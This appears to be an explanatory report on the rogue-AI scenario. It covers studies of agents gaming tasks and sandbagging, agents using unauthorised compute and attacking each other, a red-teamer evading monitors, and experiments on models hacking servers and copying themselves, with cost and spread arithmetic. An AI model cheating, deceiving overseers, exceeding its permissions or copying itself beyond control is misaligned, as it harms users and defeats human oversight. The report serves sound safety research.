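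Defenders can reply that the argument doesn't require an AI to be single-minded, only to have a strong enough drive to finish its task. Developers are strengthening that drive because customers want agents that don't give up. OpenAI, for example, had trained the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent. This is a good reply if the worry is that an AI will be overzealous, but it doesn't show that a model has any goal that outlasts its task.

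Another difficulty is that most tasks are small. An agent that has to fix a bug by lunchtime gains nothing from owning a data centre next year. Bostrom anticipated this objection and suggested that even an AI told to make exactly a million paper clips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count. However, his example assumes that the AI values any increase in certainty, however small. An AI that stopped when it was 99 per cent sure, or that had a deadline, would not behave this way.

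The same argument can also give an AI a reason to behave. If people can easily switch it off, getting caught would end its chances of achieving anything. Bostrom accepted this and concluded that good behaviour by a weak AI is little evidence of how the same AI would behave once it was strong. His point is logically sound but hard to check, because a model with no hidden aim and a model hiding one well would pass the same tests. Researchers therefore have to ask whether today's models can hide an aim at all.

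Finally, developers can train a model to accept shutdown and stay within its limits, which raises *C* in the formula. Omohundro allowed for this by describing the drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. But trainers can base rewards only on the behaviour they notice, so training rewards cheating that nobody spots.

These exchanges support a more modest conclusion than Omohundro's. The argument gives good reason to expect a capable agent to overstep its limits when it cannot otherwise complete an important task. It cannot establish whether models also acquire lasting aims in training, because that depends on how training works.

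### Cheating on hard tasks

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the broadest study of how agents behave inside the companies that make them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators collected incidents from companies' publications, private disclosures and their own tests. They rated each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended, and for deceptiveness, meaning what it had done to avoid detection.

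The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents of misbehaviour. It also reports that agents cheated in 16 per cent of the runs that appeared to succeed on METR's longest tasks. The incidents were not a random sample, so they can't show how common misbehaviour is. The 16 per cent figure is more informative because it comes from a defined set of runs, though it covers only the longest tasks.

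AI models cheat far more often when a task is hard enough. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and covers AI risk, quotes the most striking finding in METR's study, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one difficult programming task. Companies report much lower rates in their own tests, which include easier work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for the model before it.

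One agent that had to make a program run faster cheated by tampering with the timing. Another had to recreate a program from scratch, and secretly ran the original to produce the answers. A third got hold of the answer key but deliberately handed in a slightly worse answer because it reasoned that a perfect score might look suspicious. These agents were deceiving people, but in each case the deception helped them get a good mark.

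AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying that a model intended to deceive. AISI still considers the behaviour concerning because it can make a model look more capable than it is and can mislead users who cannot easily check the work. It also expects more capable models to find new ways to cheat, or to try harder to hide it.

80,000 Hours attributes the cheating to how companies train their models. Training rewards a model for convincing its graders that it has solved a problem, and a convincing fake earns the same reward as a real solution more often when solutions are harder to check. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general tendency to break rules, because the models cheat mostly on tasks they could not otherwise complete.

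### Small rogue deployments inside four companies

METR also concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment there.

The most likely motive was to get more computing power for an assigned task. Agents usually work with a limited budget of computing power, and an agent that quietly obtained more would have a better chance of finishing. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular older model through an account it had been given, but the account had run out of credit. Claude noted that the scorer would check only the results, so it found a free model from somebody else online and used that. 80,000 Hours describes the motive for rogue deployments as getting more computing power to complete assigned work, although it introduces METR's findings by saying that models could start them to pursue "their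 own independent goals", which suggests a private agenda.

Agents had the opportunity to act against their operators' wishes because staff often let them use staff permissions without approving each action, and the companies' monitoring did not cover everything those permissions allowed. To test the monitoring, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. It therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

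The agents' means were more limited. They could obtain about as much computing power as the person they worked for, run more agents on it and hide this from a casual glance. METR did not think they could conceal a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. The agents made obvious mistakes when they tried to be stealthy. Rein also wrote 16 good and 16 bad strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the good from the bad. He estimated that a Claude model attempting sabotage would get caught within days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take so many actions to achieve anything important.

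These findings describe the models of early 2026, and METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. The attack on Hugging Face that July supports the warning, since hundreds of agents worked together for days. The attack took much more skill than the cheating METR had studied in the spring, but the agents had the same kind of motive.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached, sometimes egregiously, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to experiments that deliberately stage such behaviour, which was sensible because a model that resists shutdown in an invented story may be responding to the story.

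### Agents with conflicting tasks

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how an ordinary task can give agents a reason to fight for control. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each one to convert a shared piece of software into a different programming language. The agents could not all succeed, and they started with no information about one another. The researchers let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment with several Claude models.

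Every model concluded that the other agents were deliberately blocking it, and tried to disable or outlast them. Agents locked each other out and sabotaged each other's work, in some cases with malware that copied itself. Some runs ended with one agent in control, and in others agents gave up. In a meaningful share of runs, the agents realised that contradictory instructions had caused the conflict, stopped fighting and recorded what they had done. Some of them asked for a person to step in.

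The newest model, Claude Mythos 5, ended the conflict with a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, whereas older models such as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often won by force or failed to settle it. But Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before making peace, so the 98 per cent figure overstates how much they conceded.

This is close to a small-scale demonstration of instrumental goals. Nobody had told the agents to keep control of a computer or outlast a rival, but a routine programming job was enough to make them try. The offer of a truce after winning suggests that their interest in control depended on the job, since an agent that valued control for its own sake would have had no obvious reason to make one. The researchers had built the conflict into the experiment, so the results do not show how often such conflicts happen elsewhere. Anthropic says it designed the test to mirror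 behaviour it had already seen in real use.

### Motives in the real incidents

AISI's test, in which agents deceived people on the open internet, gives a rough idea of how often one model would go too far under permissive conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it ran without the safeguards that normally limit hacking. The figure doesn't measure how often a released product would do the same.

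*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress that break-ins by its models resulted from a faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that statement. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

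The letter's wording was misleading if "misaligned goals" includes being willing to harm strangers for a test score. If the phrase means only a private agenda, the wording was more accurate, because both faults Anthropic named are forms of overzealousness.

Some sceptics think it is a mistake to talk about an AI's motives. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. But the behaviour still needs some explanation, and researchers can test whether the agent was trying to finish its task. If it was, the behaviour should fade when honest means are enough.

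An AI's motives are not always clear, even in hindsight. Moody quotes an account in which OpenAI's agents, while exchanging messages on an old German-language wiki, posed as the site's administrator for some of their edits. The investigators could not say why. This is not evidence of a hidden aim, but it is not clearly overzealousness either.

### Whether a model could hide a lasting aim

The failure to find lasting aims is reassuring only if researchers would have noticed such aims. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report therefore begins by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs the company would detect. It then argues that undiscovered, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If the first claim is wrong, much of the evidence for the second loses its value.

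Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hostile aim, and that tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would expose such an aim 80 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1 per cent:

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01.

If the model hides well enough that the tests would expose it only 20 per cent of the time, the same clean result lowers the probability only to about 4 per cent.

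Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own case, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

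METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

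Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions. Their main conclusions are critical of the company, so there is little sign that its veto power softened them.

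When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4, it judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. It also warned that the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. A year later, Anthropic's models were far more capable, but METR still could not base its judgement mainly on evidence about their goals.

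Some researchers expect AI systems to develop lasting aims as they improve. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that within a couple of years AI agents smarter than any human may have "drives and desires that diverge from those of any human overseer". This is a forecast, and he does not claim to have seen such drives in current systems.

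It is well established that AI agents sometimes overstep their limits to complete a task. They have done so in controlled tests, in incidents recorded by companies and in break-ins at real organisations. This behaviour is enough to explain an agent that steals computing power or attacks a stranger's website, and it could do serious damage if the task were important and the agent had wide access. Neither METR's study nor the break-ins disclosed since then have revealed an AI carrying a hostile aim from one task to the next. But researchers cannot yet rule out such an aim by inspecting a model, so any reassurance depends largely on models lacking the skill to hide one or to achieve much with it.

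## Whether an AI can copy itself and run without its developer

The third step of the rogue AI scenario is that an AI with a reason to leave its developer could run without the developer's machines. In the incidents of 2026, agents reached other organisations' computers, but the models directing them stayed on machines their developers could switch off. Recent experiments show that some small models can copy themselves to another computer under easy conditions, but the most capable models are much harder to move.

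### Weights, hardware and money

To run without its developer, an AI needs its weights, hardware, and either money or stolen access. A closed model would have to copy its weights past its developer's security, but an open-weight model's weights are already public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They found that it could build complete, working attacks on software without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. An agent running on this model would have strong hacking skills and would not need to steal its weights.

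The weights consist of numbers called parameters, and a computer normally keeps all of them in fast memory while the model runs. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

because a byte is eight bits. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a high-end graphics card for gaming. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits takes up about 1,000 GB. Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the file but rounds the numbers more coarsely, which can make the model's answers worse.

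Developers rarely publish the size of their best models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports an estimate of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them. The H100, a widely used data-centre chip for AI, holds 80 GB. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the rent for two of them at $5 to $8 an hour, or $2.50 to $4 each. At that price, the rent rises with the model's size as follows:

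| Parameters | Bits each | Memory for the weights | H100 chips needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | 1 | $2.50–4 |
| 122 billion | 8 | 122 GB | 2 | $5–8 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | $33–52 |
| 5 trillion | 8 | 5,000 GB | 63 | $158–252 |

Running the smallest of these models for a year would cost about $22,000 to $35,000, and running the largest would cost about $1.4 million to $2.2 million. The chip counts are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A very large model also needs fast connections between its chips, so it would run far more slowly on 63 chips connected over the internet than on 63 in one building.

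### Testing the parts separately

In 2025, AISI tested these requirements one at a time with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues designed it to test whether a model could obtain its weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep running there. The models worked in a sandbox with imitations of services such as payment companies and cloud providers.

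The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten tries, which is a lenient measure. A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of its attempts would score about 52 per cent (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Allowing ten tries may be reasonable for renting a server, where a failure matters little, but it is less reasonable for getting a file past a security team, which might respond to the first failure.

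The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the kind of identity check that financial companies use. They also struggled to get model weights past realistic defences and to set up an installation that would keep running. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, or refused to continue once they noticed the environment was simulated, so the scores may understate what they could do.

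Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. As with the earlier ARA tests, a model that passed every part might still be unable to combine them.

The models tested in 2025 are now far out of date. Air and colleagues cite later AISI figures showing that models' scores on self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests.

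Anthropic and OpenAI gave replication less weight in their safety rules, even though models were not getting worse at it. Anthropic at first treated the ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company may release a model.

### Breaking in and installing a copy

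In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested hacking and copying together. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a server and install a working language model there, along with the software and instructions it needed to act as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the installed model answered questions.

The open-weight models in the study installed copies of themselves. Agents running on Claude or GPT installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead, because outsiders have no access to the weights of Claude or GPT. The number at the end of a Qwen model's name is its parameter count in billions.

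| Model directing the agent | Model it installed | Successes, excluding refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

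The highest figure, 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, measures how well Claude could install somebody else's model, not whether it could copy itself. The 33 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B is closer to the rogue AI scenario, because that model copied itself and needed only one chip to run.

The researchers told the agents what to do, so the study measured ability rather than inclination. Some models often refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, and its success rate was 33 per cent excluding those refusals, or about 15 per cent if they count as failures.

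Claude models improved mostly at installing the software. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its attempts, but only twice got a model running there that could answer questions. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often and was much better at the steps after that.

In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the US, Finland and India in turn, with each copy breaking into the next machine. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. This was a single demonstration, and a larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B suggests that such chains often fail. In those trials, excluding refusals, copying succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second link and 6 per cent at the third.

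Air and colleagues made the break-ins easy. Each server had a simple planted flaw, no active defences, and login details that a real website would rarely expose. The researchers also told the agent which server to target and gave that server enough chips and disk space for the model. An agent on the open internet would have to find such a machine itself, and few servers have suitable chips. The team thinks this search would probably be the main obstacle.

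A model's size is another obstacle to copying itself. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, who was more worried about human attackers, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present.

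Some agents in Palisade's study avoided part of this problem by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, where the model was publicly available, instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. A closed model could not do the same, because its weights have not been released.

### A worm that finds its own targets

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by repairing the weaknesses it uses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released it 15 times on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines, including servers, workstations and smaller internet-connected devices.

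After a week, the worm had spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. Across all the runs, 306 of 954 attempts (about 32 per cent) produced a new copy of the worm. The small model usually identified the right weakness but often wrote faulty code to exploit it. The worm still spread widely because other copies could try again.

Most of the new copies had no language model of their own. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a chip that could run one, so copies elsewhere on the network had to send their questions to a model on another machine. In the main runs, the answers came from a pool of chips that the researchers provided, because they had too few to equip each simulated network separately. The 62 per cent figure therefore measures how far the worm's software spread, rather than how well it could supply its own computing power.

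Guan and colleagues tested that ability in a separate experiment, in which the worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. This is stronger evidence about independence than the larger experiment provides, though the sample is small.

The team had also made it easier for the worm to spread. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran security software. Many machines on a real network would have no weakness the worm could use. The researchers had also written special tools for copying the worm, and copying succeeded on 88 per cent of the machines it took over. But they deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

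Earlier researchers had dismissed models small enough to run on a single chip as too weak for this kind of attack. Guan and colleagues attribute their better results to the software around the model, which divided the work into stages and supplied technical facts the model lacked. People wrote that software and released the worm on purpose, so a similar attack outside the laboratory would be misuse. To escape on its own, a small model would first have to write or find comparable software.

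### Running on household devices

Palisade and the Toronto team both relied on data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether a model could use cheap household devices instead. Anthropic published their work, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October.

They first checked whether such devices could run a useful model. According to Nolan, they split a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little for the whole model. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that rate, a 1,000-token passage would take about 43 minutes. The researchers had divided up the model themselves, so this part tested the hardware, not the AI's skill.

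In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a different small model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types. This ability would matter on household devices, which vary much more than the servers in a data centre.

The experiment closest to self-replication used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one and told it to copy itself to the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model and the predecessor of GLM-5.3, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the remaining trial, according to 华尔街见闻.

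But GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself. Smaller open-weight models could do many of the individual steps but could not reliably complete the whole sequence, so the model that GLM-5.2 left on each machine probably couldn't have repeated the process.

Small models may be able to make up some of the difference by leaving notes for later copies. When they did this, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

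Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their past rate. They think small self-replicating models may become possible soon afterwards. Palisade's results make rapid improvement plausible. Version 3.5 of Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model failed to copy itself in all 25 attempts, but version 3.6 succeeded in four of 31.

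However, the estimate is for when small models could pass a simplified test. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security measures for the test. If a small model passed it by the end of the year, that would not show that it could spread through real homes.

### The charge of exaggeration

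Anthropic's study followed a warning from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet within a year. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He called the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis.

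Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed." As Nolan reports, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

Kurtzer's description is accurate, but Anthropic's researchers left the break-in out for a reason. Other tests had already shown that AI models could find and exploit weaknesses, while less was known about whether they could get a model working on an unfamiliar device. Palisade's results support that choice, since Claude Opus 4 broke in easily but had difficulty with the installation. Even so, the abilities that different models showed in different experiments shouldn't be added together, because one small model would need all of them and would have to use them on machines with ordinary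 security.

Martin's charge applies more to Amodei's warning than to the study, which says only that small models "may be" months away and reports that they make mistakes when combining the steps. The study makes open-weight models look dangerous, and Anthropic does have a commercial interest in that because it sells closed models that compete with them. But Palisade, which doesn't sell models, had already found a small model that could copy itself.

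Other experts took the study more seriously without treating it as a forecast. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, found the idea of a worm that could improvise troubling. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it was reasonable to consider the scenario after that summer's incidents, but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

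### Data centres and rented hardware

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of a powerful AI running outside its developer's control "completely unrealistic" because today's smartest models need massive data centres to run (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Very little of the world's computing equipment could host an escaped model.

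Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from new technology, argues that an AI could rent hardware from a cloud company, where its developer could not unplug it. In his account, the AI would either pay for the service itself or use the account of paying customers without their knowledge.

Aguirre is right that needing a data centre is different from needing one particular data centre. Cloud companies rent out large groups of chips, and a business could rent the 63 or more that a 5-trillion-parameter model might need. But the model would first have to get its weights out, and transferring 5,000 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 hours, compared with two minutes for a 15 GB model. It would then need more than a million dollars a year, or access to the account of someone who didn't notice a bill of that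 size. It would also still depend on a company that could shut it down, even if that company was no longer its developer.

Household devices would not solve the problem for a model this large. At least 1,250 TV boxes with 4 GB each would have to share its weights and pass results to each other over home internet connections. Even a model about 200 times smaller ran very slowly on fifteen boxes on one local network. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate that 2 million such devices, roughly as many as a real botnet called Kimwolf infected, would provide about as much computing as 40 H100 chips. That is a poor substitute for a data centre, though it might support a very large number of slow, small models.

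Thickstun's objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one of today's best models will soon copy itself across the internet, but it is much weaker for small models. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a machine with a single chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

An agent might also copy itself without copying the language model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay posted online in early 2026, describes agents that copy their instructions and memory to a new server and rent access to a model run by somebody else. Its main example is OpenClaw, a popular free program for running AI agents. All OpenClaw agents run the same program, and what distinguishes one from another is about 50 kilobytes of text, which an agent could upload in a fraction of a second.

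In the essay's harmless example, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her cloud account to rent a server and starts the copy there. A rogue version would do this without being asked, or carry on after its owner had stopped paying attention.

Such an agent would need a server and access to a model. The server could be very cheap, or even free, because the model runs elsewhere. The model's owner would charge for each use, so the agent would eventually need an income. It might do small paid jobs, ask for donations, issue cryptocurrency or run scams. The essay reports that people were already trying to make agents pay for themselves in such ways, and that many attempts failed. Some people might also help an agent on purpose. One developer had announced a project to create and release self-replicating agents.

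This way of copying needs far less skill than moving weights and could let the agent use a much better model than it could take with it. But the agent would depend on the model's owner, who could refuse to serve it. The agent could then switch to another company or to an open-weight model, if one was good enough. According to the essay, only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents in early 2026, but open-weight models have improved since then.

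The model doing a personality self-replicator's reasoning would still run on a company's machines, so the replicator would not have fully escaped. Its copies could still form a rogue deployment if nobody had authorised them. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are costly but do not threaten civilisation, and describes copying weights as more dangerous. It credits RepliBench with describing the idea first.

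### Leaving a smaller model behind

A large model that cannot move its own weights might install a small one to carry on its work, as Claude did in Palisade's study. It might also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Air and colleagues list both as ways a capable AI could do without the hardware it would otherwise need.

Whether this would count as the AI escaping depends on its aim. If an agent was only trying to finish a task, a written description of the task might be enough for its replacement to continue. A lasting aim would be harder to pass on, because training puts it in the weights, and a different model has different weights. The replacement might also refuse. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 requests in the first stage of Palisade's experiment, although rewording the request often got it to comply. Distillation might preserve more of the original's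 aims, but the large model would need data, computing power and time to do it unnoticed.

The small replacement model would also be less capable. The worm in the Toronto study often found the right weakness but failed to exploit it because its small model wrote faulty code. A large model could write better code for it beforehand, but could not help with later problems unless the two stayed in contact, which would make the small model dependent on the developer's machines again.

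The gap is narrowing, because small models keep gaining abilities that only large ones had before. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one chip, matched GPT-5.4's success rate in Palisade's test within weeks of GPT-5.4's release. The best models will probably stay ahead of those that fit on cheap hardware, but a small model can be dangerous without matching them if it is good enough to keep finding poorly protected machines that can run it. No published experiment has yet shown a small model doing that on the open internet, or a leading closed model getting its own weights out and running them elsewhere.

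## Whether an escaped AI could spread and resist shutdown

An AI running on someone else's hardware would not be a problem for long if people could find and delete it. In the fourth step of the rogue AI scenario, copies multiply faster than defenders remove them, so shutting down any one machine changes little. No AI has done this outside a laboratory. The evidence comes from simple arithmetic, the history of ordinary computer worms and a long-running argument among researchers.

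### Growth against removal

Let *T* be the number of days in which the copies would double if nobody interfered, and *m* the share of copies that defenders remove each day. The net daily growth rate is

*r* = ln 2 / *T* − *m*,

where ln 2, about 0.69, converts a doubling time into a daily rate. A population that starts with *N*₀ copies has *N*₀ × exp(*rt*) copies after *t* days, so it grows when *r* is positive and shrinks when *r* is negative.

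Suppose there are 10 copies and the number doubles every three days. If nobody removes any, there are about 10,000 after 30 days. If defenders remove 25 per cent a day, the net daily growth rate, *r*, is 0.231 − 0.25 = −0.019, and about six copies remain after 30 days. If defenders remove only 20 per cent a day, *r* is +0.031, and there are about 25 copies after 30 days and 2,700 after six months.

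Growth stops when *m* equals ln 2 / *T*, so slower copying makes the defenders' job much easier:

| Doubling time | Daily removal that stops growth | Average life of a copy at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 23% | 4 days |
| 1 week | 10% | 10 days |
| 30 days | 2.3% | 43 days |
| 150 days | 0.5% | 7 months |

These figures assume that defenders remove copies steadily through the day. A single daily sweep would need to catch slightly fewer copies, 21 per cent, to halt the growth of a population that doubles every three days.

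A small population can also die out by luck. If copies multiply and disappear independently of each other, and *m* is below the level that stops growth, the chance that all of them eventually disappear is

(*m* × *T* / ln 2) raised to the power *N*₀.

At 20 per cent removal and a three-day doubling time, 10 copies have about a 24 per cent chance of dying out, while 100 copies have less than a one-in-a-million chance. This is a strong reason to catch an escape early.

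In practice, neither *T* nor *m* would stay fixed. Doubling slows once copies have used up the easy targets. Removal could rise sharply if defenders found something all the copies shared, or fall if the copies became better at hiding. Copying can be quick. In Palisade's study, a small model made three successive copies in under three hours on machines prepared for the purpose. On the open internet, the time needed to find suitable machines would probably determine the doubling time.

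### The Morris worm of 1988

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. Within a day it had reached universities, military sites and medical research centres. A common estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines. If it did so within that day, starting from one machine, the number infected doubled about every two hours. To stop that number growing, administrators would have had to clean each machine within about three hours of infection.

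Defenders had little chance of stopping the worm. Most computers were open by default, and no organisation had the job of coordinating a response. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from messages explaining how to remove the worm.

The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not keep it out by faking an infection. This made the damage worse, because copies accumulated until machines slowed to a halt. The slowdown also made the worm easier to notice, and a less noticeable program might have lasted longer.

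Programmers at several universities analysed the worm's code and circulated fixes within days. The fixes worked because every copy relied on the same few weaknesses. The American military's research agency, DARPA, soon funded a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

An AI worm could remove that advantage by working out a different attack for each machine, as the worm in the Toronto study did. But Morris's program could run on almost any machine it entered, whereas an AI that carries its own model needs a fairly powerful one. Defenders now also have security software, automatic updates and response teams, none of which were common in 1988. The Morris worm is good evidence that, for a day or two, software can spread faster than people can contain it, but weaker evidence about the following months, when an escaped AI would have to pay for its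 hardware or keep stealing it.

### Paying for each copy

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at a French AI safety centre, Segerie (2024) argues that an AI must cover its own computing costs to survive. If a chip costs $1 an hour, the AI must earn at least $1 an hour, continuously and without help, or it will run out of money. A copy that earns more can save up for another copy, which can do the same, so the number of copies grows exponentially until something limits it. Segerie expected the number to level off eventually.

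The condition connects directly to the growth model. If starting a new copy costs *S*, and each copy earns *e* an hour and pays *c* an hour for its hardware, the copies double every

*S* / (*e* − *c*) hours.

Suppose each copy of an AI pays $1 an hour to rent computing power, and starting a new copy requires 30 days' rent in advance, or $720. A copy that earns $1.20 an hour saves 20 cents an hour, so it needs 150 days to fund a new one. Defenders could stop this population from growing by removing one copy in 200 each day. A copy that earns $2 an hour needs only 30 days, and defenders would have to remove about one in 43 each day. Copies that only break even can't fund replacements, so their population would shrink if defenders removed any of them.

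An escaped AI may not make much profit from honest work. If it is an open-weight model, anyone else can run the same model without having to hide, and can charge less for the same work. The escaped AI's copies would also compete with each other for customers. Crime could pay better, but it would give victims and the police a reason to look for the culprit.

One commenter on Segerie's essay argued that people would run self-supporting AIs before an escaped AI managed to support itself. An AI that can cover its own costs can probably make a profit, so somebody would set up a company to run such agents. The commenter found this more alarming than Segerie's scenario, because the owner would have a reason to let the agents adapt in whatever direction raised profits. An escaped AI would also have to compete with a well-funded business using the same technology.

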